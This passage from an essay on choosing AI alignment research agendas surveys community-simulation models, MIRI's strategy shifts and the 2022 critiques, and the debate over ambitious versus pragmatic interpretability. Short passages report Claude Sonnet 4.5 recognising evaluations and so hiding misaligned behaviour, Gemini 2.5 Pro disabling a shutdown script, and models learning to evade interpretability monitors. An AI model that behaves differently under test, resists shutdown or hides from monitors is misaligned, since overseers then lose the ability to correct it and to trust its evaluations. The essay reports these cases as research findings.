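The simulation also shows how a field could undervalue its explorers. In mixed groups at a range of ten, the average extractor was more than four times as productive as the average explorer, although the group needed both. A funder who compared only each scientist's own discoveries would stop paying for explorers. Thoma suggests that prestige and grants reserved for novel work may offset this disadvantage. An alignment researcher on a neglected agenda could be like the explorers, with few results of her own but a large effect on what others work on next. A researcher whose agenda leads nowhere could also have few results, and the two may look the same for years.

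### Copying a better approach instead of the best

On a map with two smooth hills, a scientist who climbs steadily will reach a high peak. Real research problems may have many peaks, most of them mediocre. To represent these, modellers borrowed the NK landscape from biology, where Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin had used it to study how genes jointly affect an organism's fitness. In the borrowed model, an approach is a list of N yes-or-no choices, written as a string of 1s and 0s. K is the number of other choices that affect how much each choice contributes to the approach's score. If K is 0, each choice can be improved separately and there is a single peak. As K rises, a change that helps one approach may ruin another, and the landscape becomes rugged. If every choice depends on all the others, knowing an approach's score doesn't help predict the score of an approach that differs by a single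 choice.

*Better than best* (Wu 2024) uses landscapes with 20 choices, which allow more than a million approaches. It compares two communities, each with 100 scientists linked at random. In most rounds, a scientist changes one of her choices and keeps the change if her score goes up. At regular intervals, she looks at the approaches of the scientists she is linked to. In one community everyone copies the best approach they can see, while in the other each scientist picks at random among the approaches that are better than her own. Anyone who can't see a better approach keeps experimenting on her own.

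The scientists who copied the best were ahead early on and agreed sooner, but the others usually ended up with a higher score. An example with three choices shows how this can happen. The scores are invented:

| Approach | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Researcher A starts at 110 with a score of 5, B at 001 with 4, and C at 101 with 2. If they copy the best, B and C both move to 110. The only single change that improves on 110 leads to 111, which scores 7. Any single change from 111 lowers the score, so all three stay there and never find 000, which scores 9 and was one change away from where B started.

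Now suppose each of them picks at random among the better approaches. B still moves to 110, because only A is doing better. But C can see two better approaches and has an even chance of choosing 001, the one B is leaving. If she does, she has a one in three chance of finding 000 each time she tries a change. With two tries before they next compare results, the group has a 28% chance overall of reaching the highest peak. With four tries, the chance is 40%. If they compare results in every round, the chance is zero, because C sees A's higher score and leaves 001 before she has tried anything.

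The rule can also backfire. If 000 scored 6 instead of 9, C might find it first and draw A and B there before either had reached 111, leaving the group stuck at 6. Wu describes cases like this and reports that the advantage of "better" over "best" is less reliable when scientists learn from each other in every round.

More links between scientists greatly lowered the final scores of the community that copied the best, while the second community kept doing well. That second community's rule is another way to get Zollman's transient diversity without keeping people uninformed, and nobody ever has to move to an approach that scores worse than her current one. Scientists are still tempted to free-ride, though. In communities that used both rules, everyone eventually reached the same approach, but those who copied the best had higher scores along the way. These mixed communities finished ahead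 of those where everyone copied the best and behind those where nobody did.

As the example shows, a newcomer can judge an agenda's present results separately from what it could lead to. She might correctly think that the current version of an agenda will fail and still join it, because she expects a few changes to make it better than the leading agenda. Wu's scientists have no such expectations and preserve promising approaches by chance, which a researcher with some insight into her subject should be able to improve on.

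### What depends on the landscape

In all these models, a group does badly when its members crowd into the same few places too soon. It is much less clear whether the group also needs a variety of strategies. Thoma's mixed groups benefited from that variety when scientists could see far enough. In Wu's simulations and in the corrected version of Weisberg and Muldoon's, a group whose members all followed one good rule did better than the mixed groups.

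The shape of the landscape also affects how much scientists should learn from each other. Alexander and colleagues simulated groups on NK landscapes in which everyone adopted any single change that had helped somebody else. When the contributions of different combinations of choices were random, copying made almost no difference, because a change that suits one approach may not suit another. When the contributions followed a regular pattern, copying made progress much faster, about four times as fast in one typical setting. They conclude that nobody can recommend mavericks, or any other strategy, for science in general without knowing the shape of the landscape.

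They add that mavericks could do badly if scientists sometimes misjudge an approach, because a maverick avoids a peak that an earlier visitor wrongly reported as flat. A maverick in 1955 would not have looked for stomach bacteria, because Palmer had already done so.

Alexander and colleagues suspect that the shape of real landscapes may be unknowable. Nobody could map a million approaches, but a field might learn how rugged its problem is from a sample of paired studies that differ in one respect and score their results in the same way. On a random NK landscape, changing one choice redraws about K + 1 of the N contributions to the score, so the correlation between neighbouring approaches is roughly 1 − (K + 1)/N. With 20 choices, the correlation falls from 0.95 when K is 0 to 0.70 when K is 5 and 0.45 when K is 10. Several teams could also start from very different approaches and improve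 them step by step without copying each other. If they all end up with similar methods, there are probably few peaks.

Both tests require researchers to publish their failures, since a sample of successes would make the landscape look smoother and higher than it is. They also require agreement about what to measure. According to *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity*, models of this kind assume that scientists with the same evidence agree on how valuable an approach is. Alignment researchers often don't. Even if they agreed on a score, they could measure it only on existing AI systems, but they care most about the landscape for more capable ones.

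A rough answer would still help the newcomer interpret an agenda's record. If small changes to its methods usually produce similar results, several failures count against the versions that nobody has tried. If the results vary widely with each change, the same failures are much weaker evidence, and the agenda may be worth a few more attempts from different starting points.

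## MIRI and its critics: must an agenda promise a full solution to be worth pursuing?

In Kitcher's story, everyone agrees that a method solves the chemists' problem if it finds the molecule's structure. But an alignment method can do everything its inventors hope for and still leave the most dangerous part of the problem unsolved. So when the newcomer gives an agenda a 60% chance of working, she also has to ask how much of the problem would remain if it worked. Alignment researchers argued about this publicly in 2022, and some of the most severe critics of existing agendas worked at MIRI, which had recently given up on one of its own.

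### An agenda abandoned for being too slow

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. It first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, theoretical research into how an ideal machine would reason and make decisions.

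*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), by Soares and Fallenstein, set out the main problems. One is logical uncertainty, or how to reason well about mathematical claims that one hasn't had time to work out. Another is how a machine could have good grounds to trust a successor more intelligent than itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, explains the underlying difficulty with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he is outside of, larger than, and able to affect only through the controls. Emmy is part of the world she acts in, so she has to reason about herself as one more object in it. Existing theories of rational action describe Alexei, but a real AI system would be in Emmy's position. MIRI hoped that a better theory of agents like Emmy would make it easier to build machines whose aims people could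 understand and direct.

In 2017 MIRI started a second programme to look for ways to build AI without relying on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments that train today's neural networks. Its *2018 Update* (2018) explained the new directions and a policy of keeping research private by default.

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reports how the programme ended. Nate Soares, the executive director, wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. They thought they were moving too slowly for a field that was "working under a deadline". Soares and many others still had some hope in the underlying theory, but rescuing the project would take time away from looking for a better one. In Laudan's terms, they judged the agenda no longer worth pursuing but did not reject the ideas behind it. Some staff left,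 some tried to save the old lines of research, and others began new experiments. The theoretical work on agents like Emmy continued.

### Soares on the hard part of the problem

Soares was no more hopeful about other people's work. In a 2022 post, he asked whether each of about a dozen proposals would help with what he considers the central difficulty. He expects an AI system will at some point become capable across many fields very quickly, while the good behaviour people trained into it fails to carry over. He calls this the sharp left turn and compares it to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but once people were clever enough, they invented birth control.

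One proposal is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were planning to deceive anybody. Soares replies that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system directed at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making as much diamond as possible. Truth is much harder to define than diamond, so the proposal would work only if somebody had already solved the problem of directing such a system at a chosen goal.

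Another agenda is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for methods that would work even in the worst case. In the version Soares discusses, developers train one AI system to report what another knows, including any thoughts of deception. He compares the reporter to a brain scanner that researchers have tuned on animals throughout evolution. The scanner might read the visual cortex very well and then fail when one species suddenly takes up abstract mathematics. If the reporter did keep pace with the other system, developers would need a way to keep the reporter honest, which is the problem they started with.

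Soares is kinder to John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. Wentworth suspects that the structure of the world leads very different minds to form the same concepts, in which case people could learn to recognise those concepts inside an AI system and perhaps choose which of them it pursues. Soares doubts the hypothesis and does not expect the agenda to succeed, but he applauds it because success would solve a large part of the problem.

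So Soares doesn't ask that an agenda will probably succeed, or even that it would solve everything. His test depends on a product:

chance of helping with the hard part = (chance that the agenda achieves its own goal) × (chance that achieving this goal helps with the hard part)

The newcomer's 60% and 10% cover only the first factor. Suppose, using invented figures for the second, that achieving the 60% agenda's goal has a 2% chance of helping with the hard part, and achieving the 10% agenda's goal has a 50% chance. The products are 1.2% and 5%, so the agenda that is less likely to achieve its goal is about four times as promising.

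Soares counted about three approaches, all with MIRI's support, that were attacking some of the hard part, and one or two others that might help if they succeeded wildly. Two more might make AI slightly safer if somebody else solved the central problem. At least nine assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it. He predicted "death by problem not assailed". He would start to think the odds were favourable if there were a hundred largely unrelated agendas, each as unlikely to succeed as natural abstractions but aimed at the right target. A hundred independent attempts with a 1% chance each would indeed give a 63% chance of at least one success, but if they all failed for the same reason, the chance would stay close to 1%.

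The verdicts depend heavily on whether the sharp left turn will happen. Someone who expects good behaviour and capability to improve together during training will think many of the nine proposals are reasonable attempts. Soares answers that the problem might turn out to be easy, but that hoping so isn't a plan for solving it. That is fair, but the post summarises his views and does not try to prove that the turn will happen. It also presents the proposals as dialogue from imagined versions of colleagues, most of whom had no chance to correct it, and Soares apologises for this.

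A fictional version of Owen Cotton-Barratt defends truthful AI. The real Cotton-Barratt replied that he and his co-authors had never meant it to solve the hard part. They hoped that truthful systems would help society deal with difficult problems, and that the topic would attract talented people who weren't working on alignment. He agreed that more researchers should aim at the central problems. But he could not yet see the hard part clearly, and he worried that if he worked on it too early, he would later find he had missed the point.

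### Low odds and convenient assumptions

A researcher who accepts that every agenda will probably fail may be tempted to choose one and act as if it will work. Yudkowsky warned against this on 1 April 2022, in a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Some readers suspected a joke because of the date, but he had said much the same in conversations published the previous year.

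Yudkowsky thought humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI was close to zero, and suggested that people measure their work by how much it adds to the logarithm of the odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%, so the two gains count about equally. Small gains therefore look worth working for even when the situation is nearly hopeless. The measure changes how a researcher feels about her options more than it changes which one she chooses, because from any starting point, the project that adds more to the probability of survival also adds more to the log odds.

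The post then considers somebody with a clever scheme who reasons that if its assumptions are false, everybody will die whatever she does, so she may as well take them to be true. Yudkowsky's main practical objection is that people repeat this argument each time they learn something discouraging, and rarely keep count of the assumptions they have made.

Suppose a plan works only if all of these are true:

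1. AI capabilities grow gradually.
2. Good behaviour carries over to new abilities.
3. People can still understand the system's reasoning.
4. The leading developer adopts the method.
5. No rival releases a dangerous system first.

If a researcher makes five independent assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The researcher is then planning for a world that very probably doesn't exist, even though no single assumption seemed unlikely.

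Real assumptions may not be independent. If gradual growth has a 50% chance, and each of the other four would have an 80% chance once the earlier ones held, the chance that all five hold is 0.5 × 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 20%. The researcher should therefore estimate the chance of each assumption given that the earlier ones are true. Even a plan with a 3% chance may be worth pursuing, since her alternatives may be worse, but she should use the 3% when she compares them.

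Yudkowsky also expected that if humanity survived, it would be because something went unexpectedly well and people with an accurate view of their situation were ready to use it. Nobody can check this expectation against past cases, but it gives a researcher a reason to prefer skills and tools that would be useful in many futures over a plan that fits only one.

Jeffrey Ladish disliked the talk of dying and replied that month with *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, outs are the cards that could still save a player who is losing badly. She plays to her outs by making moves that let her win if she draws one. Ladish shares Yudkowsky's dislike of comfortable assumptions. But he thinks any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and that it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely to happen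 in time.

Both cases involve multiplying small chances, but they justify different amounts of work. If a plan has five necessary parts, each with a 50% chance of success, a researcher who raises her part's chance to 60% raises the whole plan's chance from 3.1% to 3.75%, an improvement of a fifth. Her work becomes more valuable if somebody later finds a better way to do one of the other parts. But assuming that capabilities will grow gradually doesn't make gradual growth more likely, and a method that relies on this assumption is useless if it is false.

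This defence works only if the part is necessary, or at least useful to several plans, which is hard to establish when nobody has a complete plan. Readers of Ladish's post also pointed out that alignment researchers, unlike card players, can't list their outs. People who stake everything on the outs they can see may ruin others they have missed.

### What a mistaken agenda can teach

Adam Shimi (2022), in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, started from equally low credences and reached a more cheerful conclusion. Shimi, a researcher at the alignment company Conjecture, would not have bet on any existing proposal. He nevertheless wanted more people to work on many of them, and went through seven examples. Four of them show the pattern:

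| Agenda | Shimi's doubt | What he thinks it offers |
|---|---|---|
| ELK | He disagrees with how it states the problem and with each proposed solution | People have to solve the problem or explain why they can't |
| Steven Byrnes's work on brain-like AI | Other kinds of advanced AI may well come first | A reliable way to apply findings from neuroscience to alignment |
| Natural abstractions | The hypothesis may be false, or too hard to use | New ideas about why small errors in describing human values could matter so much |
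| Alex Turner's theorems on power-seeking | They may neglect how an AI system would spend its power | Hints about which ways of choosing goals would make it seek less power |

Shimi takes the idea of a productive mistake from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who admired his friend Yutaka Taniyama for making many mistakes, "mostly in the right direction". Andrew Wiles later proved Fermat's Last Theorem by way of a conjecture the two men had formulated. Shimi also points out that Copernicus's model of the planets did not at first predict observations as well as Ptolemy's, and that computer scientists have learned more by studying why certain problems are hard than by waiting for clean solutions.

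Shimi concludes from this that ten different researchers are worth more to the field than ten copies of the best one, because each way of looking at a problem yields less new evidence the longer people use it. Kitcher's return functions also level off, but they track the chance of success instead of the amount of evidence.

Like Kitcher, Shimi picks his historical examples with hindsight, so they don't help anyone recognise a productive mistake in advance. Alignment also has a narrower target than science in general. A chemist who fails to find one substance may discover another and have a successful career, but an alignment agenda that produces interesting mathematics may do nothing for AI safety. Shimi expected the field to have only 5 to 15 years, and his response was to study how scientists could make discoveries faster.

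Shimi does set a minimum standard. The researchers he praises all understand the basic dangers, such as the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek power. Most of the benefits he lists had already appeared when he wrote, as better questions, shared vocabulary or useful mathematics, so they are easier to check than a promise that failure will be instructive one day. Soares's complaint could still apply, because an agenda can improve the discussion for years without bringing anyone closer to a solution. He and Shimi disagree less about ELK than their tones suggest, since neither expects its current proposals to succeed. Soares judges those proposals by what they would solve, whereas Shimi is interested in what people learn by trying them.

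### Three reasons to work on a likely failure

Buck Shlegeris, who had worked at MIRI and later led the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defended work on alignment techniques that he considered insufficient. He thought that no known technique, or combination of techniques, would reliably align AI systems far more intelligent than people. For instance, the best imaginable tool for explaining a neural network would not help if the network relied on concepts too complicated for any human to grasp. But an insufficient technique might be enough for systems slightly better than people, which could then help with the rest of the research. It might also become part of a better method, or a team might learn how to run large experiments by working on it. He admitted that a more elegant method might eventually make all this work redundant, as deep learning did with much of the earlier research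 on computer vision.

Shlegeris's condition was that researchers remember these techniques are insufficient. He complained that people go from calling a strategy useful to suggesting it might be all anyone needs, even when they can already foresee flaws that might appear only in more powerful systems.

Researchers can have three separate reasons to pursue an agenda that will probably fail. It may have a small chance of solving the whole problem, it may produce a useful part of a solution, or its failure may provide information. Each reason can be good, but each needs its own evidence, because advocates who switch between them whenever somebody objects can defend almost any agenda.

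A researcher who justifies her agenda by a small chance of full success has to describe how it could lead to safe AI, list the assumptions this requires, and multiply their probabilities. She also needs to show that her own work would noticeably raise the overall chance of success.

An agenda's overall odds of success matter less if it could produce a useful part of a solution. The researcher should be able to say who could use that part, what else they would need, and whether it would still work if AI systems changed considerably. Work on natural abstractions and work on truthful AI might both qualify. The main danger is that a developer treats a partial solution as a complete one. A tool that catches most deceptive behaviour could make the world less safe if it led a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

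Of the benefits a failed agenda can bring, information depends on the most conditions, because researchers have to notice the failure, understand its cause and tell others early enough for someone to change course. MIRI's 2017 programme did not meet all of these conditions. Its leaders noticed that it wasn't working, but Soares could not tell whether the fault lay in how they had carried out the work, in the difficulty of the subject or in the theory itself.

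Suppose MIRI's researchers had initially given the theory a 30% chance of being right, and that a project like theirs would fail 70% of the time if the theory was right and 90% of the time if it was wrong. The failure should then lower their estimate only to 25%. If the project would have failed just 10% of the time with a correct theory, the same failure should lower their estimate to less than 5%. Outsiders could learn even less, since the institute kept most of the work private. Four years later, readers were still asking MIRI for a postmortem of its theoretical research.

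In the earlier example, the newcomer's 10% agenda had an expected gain of 7.3, compared with 6.4 for the 60% agenda, because failing at the 10% agenda was still worth 7. If people could learn the lesson from only half of such failures, its expected gain would drop to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 7 = 4.15. The 10% agenda would stay ahead only if they could learn the lesson from more than about 86% of failures. Few alignment researchers can promise that, though a physicist with a no-lose argument often can.

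Soares's view of AI progress further weakens the case for pursuing an agenda for the information it yields. Some of his opponents had said that if he was right, experiments would reveal it and they would change their minds. Soares replied that he did not expect much more evidence before the sharp left turn. On this view, a method could pass every test on today's systems and fail only when it was too late to learn from the failure. Someone who expects gradual progress has more reason to pursue an agenda for information, because its flaws should show up while the systems are still weak enough to correct.

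### MIRI turns to policy

In 2022 Soares still wanted far more people to work on the hard part of alignment. By January 2024 he and Yudkowsky thought that people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting technical alignment. That month MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It wanted governments to agree internationally to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It thought this was very unlikely to happen, but had a better chance of saving humanity than anything else it knew of. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's comparative advantage.

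In June 2024 the Agent Foundations team left MIRI to work independently. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic about getting significant results in time. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier AI research, though it still supported some alignment work. In a passage MIRI reproduces from their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise call the default outcome lethal but the situation "not hopeless", because people can still prevent superintelligence. MIRI's publications in 2026 included AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, and a memo on China's willingness to cooperate on AI governance.

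Some readers thought the institute had given up on research too easily. One argued in reply to the January announcement that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, and that many of them shared basic assumptions. Late nineteenth-century physicists had likewise spent decades looking for the ether, the supposed medium for light, before Einstein did without it. So a slow decade for a few like-minded people is weak evidence that nobody can make faster progress, although the Einstein example, like Shimi's, was chosen because it ended well.

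Another reader asked why MIRI would stop funding research that people could do during the pause it wanted. A staff member answered that MIRI might sponsor other alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in this team's work. MIRI's own estimates help explain why. In 2022 Soares estimated that theoretical research of this kind, at its recent pace, would take a century to yield an adequate understanding of minds. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that AI with general human-level abilities was nine years away. A ten-year pause would extend that to 19 years, less than a fifth of the time Soares thought the research would need.

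But the estimate of a century was based on the pace of what Soares put at three to six people. He suggested that fifty might have a better chance of finding a shortcut. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, fifty would need about ten years to do what five would do in a hundred. With the diminishing returns Kitcher describes, they would probably need longer, perhaps much longer. Even so, a researcher who accepted MIRI's low odds for the existing effort could reasonably join it if she expected a pause and many new colleagues.

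## Interpretability: whether to keep trying to reverse-engineer whole networks after poor results

When MIRI gave up on its 2017 programme, outsiders could learn little from the failure because most of the work was private. In 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind also lost faith in much of its agenda, but it published its experiments and reasoning. Other researchers read the same results and carried on. Their disagreement must be about something other than the odds of full success, since hardly anyone in the dispute thinks full success is likely.

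### Reading a network

Engineers design the procedure that trains a neural network, but they don't write the resulting program, which is stored as millions or billions of numbers called parameters. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what these numbers do, and its most ambitious branch tries to reverse-engineer whole networks. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering* summarises the hope that people who understood a network's mechanisms could predict its behaviour in new situations, check it for dangerous aims and perhaps change those aims safely.

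As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A single activation rarely stands for a single idea, because the network has more concepts than activations and spreads each concept across many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network trained to undo this. It learns a large dictionary of features and represents each list of activations as a mixture of a few of them. Ideally, one feature would be active whenever the text contains a question and another whenever it mentions violence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. But nobody could check the dictionaries directly, because nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts.

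### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 the Google DeepMind team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) reported an indirect test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals, they should already do something useful that simpler tools could not. They tested SAEs on detecting users who want help with something harmful, including users who add a jailbreak (text meant to get around a model's refusals).

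The team used the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a Google chat model. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks the classifiers had not seen. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters.

The main comparison method was a linear probe, which learns a weight for each activation from labelled examples and adds up the weighted activations. Probes take little compute and explain very little. The team expected a classifier built on a few readable SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

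The linear probe instead generalized better than the classifiers built on SAE features. The team scored each classifier by the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A classifier that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

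To see whether the SAEs were losing information, the team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. This lowered the score by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts. On unfamiliar prompts, it lowered the score by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with the one that had extra training. The share of unfamiliar prompt pairs that the probe misjudged rose from about 0.1% to 4 or 5%.

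The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs, because they had helped clean the data. The team used one feature to discover that only the harmless training prompts included questions, and removed such differences before training the probes. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found similar flaws with simpler methods. They also found that combining SAEs with ordinary classifiers under difficult conditions did not consistently beat using ordinary classifiers alone. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they found a strong method to compare with.

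Smith and colleagues did not think any single failure should change people's minds much. They gave SAE research lower priority because several groups had failed on different tasks and most of the successes were narrow. They speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs. They said they might return if somebody made significant progress on the main faults of SAEs, or if they found an important and tractable direction themselves.

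Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought the Google DeepMind team was partly wrong to blame sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the poor results. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not help a classifier with unfamiliar prompts, so the experiment was weaker evidence about SAEs than about whether this task needed interpretability. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, replied that he had changed his mind because of the whole pattern of results, and that harmful intent is the sort of thing a useful tool ought to find.

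*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later avoided this ambiguity by testing SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The Google DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs rebuild activations, but this result suggests that an SAE can do this fairly well even when most of its features are wrong.

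All this is strong evidence against current SAEs, but weaker evidence against reverse-engineering, because a different method might still make networks understandable.

### The case for pragmatism

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further, announcing a move away from complete reverse-engineering towards whatever helps with concrete safety problems. It recommends that researchers choose a goal that matters for advanced AI, find a "proxy task" that measures progress towards it on today's models, and try the simplest methods first.

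The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When researchers there tested the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, its rate of misaligned behaviour on their existing tests had dropped to 0%. Unfortunately, the model had become better at recognising tests. The researchers compared its activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction that tracked this recognition, and subtracted that direction while the model ran. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had repaired the test with very little understanding of the model, and SAEs had not done better. (An intervention like this could itself cause bad behaviour, a possibility the team considers but doubts in this case.)

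Sometimes the simplest method doesn't involve looking inside the network. The team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused the model. When they told it clearly that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

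The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values work that would be useful in two to five. It tries to learn within two weeks whether a direction is promising. Nanda (2025) makes much the same case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda that year, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of interpretability "probably dead".

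### The case for carrying on

Within days, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published a reply of sorts, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao admits that fully understanding neural networks "might not even be possible", but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying.

Gao gives two reasons for wanting more than quick results. First, some questions are hard to settle from a model's behaviour, such as whether it is scheming against its developers. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer. Full understanding would be like using a debugger, which often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Second, future AI will probably differ from today's, and people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

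Gao also thinks the ambitious programme can measure its progress. Researchers can replace part of a network with their explanation of it and see how much worse the network performs. He says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker tests and make them harder as their methods improve. A well-known 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. Gao's group has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer work because his group trained new models to be easy to understand, whereas the 2022 researchers had to explain an existing model. His next milestone is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's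 2018 language model.

### What they disagree about

| | Google DeepMind's team | Gao |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of full understanding | Far out of reach, though not ruled out | Uncertain, and perhaps zero |
| What people should work on | Mostly pragmatic projects, with some people still on ambitious ones | Ambitious projects, because the payoff is so large |
| How to judge progress | Results on tasks that matter for safety | Increasingly strict tests of whether explanations are accurate |

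Neither side gives a probability, but they disagree little about the first row, and less about the second than it seems. Google DeepMind calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and says that it need not stop. Its advice is for the marginal researcher, the next person deciding what to work on, who it thinks would usually achieve more with pragmatic work. One of Gao's critics called full understanding unattainable because a person would have to show that nothing hidden in the network invalidates the explanation. That critic still wanted most of the ambitious agendas to continue as part of a portfolio.

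The deeper disagreement is about how usefulness grows with understanding. Marks thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful. On this view, each improvement in understanding brings some benefit, so years without practical results are a bad sign. Supporters of the ambitious programme expect much of the benefit to come late, because a partial explanation can miss the one mechanism that matters. If they are right, a programme could be going well and still perform worse than simple probes on almost every task. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the related complaint that judging interpretability against methods with lower overheads preserves "whatever cleared that bar, not whatever produced understanding".

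This argument lets researchers discount poor results from the ambitious programme, so it needs limits. Gao's accuracy tests provide one, because an explanation should become more accurate even before it becomes useful. But the history of SAEs suggests that accuracy alone is not enough, because researchers can spend a long time improving a measure that doesn't reflect what they want.

They also disagree about how long simple methods will keep working. One of Gao's readers argued that once developers use an interpretability tool to correct a model, they give the model an incentive to hide what the tool detects. Methods based on deeper understanding might be harder to evade. The reader thought an agenda should count as promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Someone who expects dangerous systems in three years has much less reason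 to accept that standard.

The two sides also don't agree on how many researchers work on each approach. The Google DeepMind team thinks most interpretability researchers prefer curiosity-driven science to pragmatic work, but finds it "pretty hard to tell" whether reverse-engineering has too many researchers. Dan Hendrycks, who left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in AI safety, replied to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that reverse-engineering had been dominant for years and that the outcome was "entirely foreseeable". Another commenter thought too many people were giving up on fundamental science, and doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their work was for.

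### New results in 2026

The most substantial new result for the ambitious side is *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026), which takes apart a small language model's parameters instead of its activations and does not use SAEs. It splits the model's 24 main weight matrices into simple pieces. The training aims for a split in which only a few pieces matter for any given input and the others can be removed in any combination, even one an adversary chooses to do the most damage.

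The team ended up with about 10,000 active pieces, and the model needs about 205 of them at each position in a text. Many of the pieces were easy to interpret. They traced how the model closes brackets and rewrote by hand part of how it predicts emotions.

The explanation is still far from complete. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed pieces that should not have mattered, the model did about as well as the original had after 8% to 27% of its training, depending on how they removed them. When other researchers had earlier replaced just one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE, the figure was 10%, so this is probably an advance, although the two models may not be comparable. The decomposition partly withstood an adversarial search for damaging combinations of removals when the search ran for 20 steps, but it failed completely when the search ran for 160. The model also has only 67 million parameters,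 while the one in the harmful-prompt experiment was more than 130 times larger.

Work in this direction continued with *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) and *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (August 2026). The July paper cites a warning from earlier in the year that explanations of such models may be "interpretable yet unfaithful", meaning they make sense to people but misdescribe what the network does.

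In their survey, Barez and colleagues also describe new results from the pragmatic side, including a 2026 study that found internal features linked to emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly much more widely. The features sometimes revealed the problem before behavioural tests did. But Barez and colleagues also report that steering and monitoring tools can stop working without warning when a model's inputs change. They rate the pragmatic approach high on scalability and medium on robustness to deception, and the ambitious approach low on scalability but high on robustness. The high robustness rating is about what full understanding would offer, since the results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings. They leave open how the field should divide its resources.

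Researchers still work in both camps. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on the pragmatic agenda. It lists Nanda and Marks, but also Lee Sharkey, who helped lead the parameter work and is listed under reverse-engineering too, so the two groups overlap. Sharkey and three of his main co-authors work at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in believing, as its *On Optimism for Interpretability* says, that it can make the most advanced AI systems understandable.

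### Staying when others leave

The case for following Google DeepMind's advice gets weaker as more researchers follow it. The team says it looks forward to a time when pragmatic work is no longer neglected. By then, the next researcher might contribute more by trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, unless that field had become too small to function.

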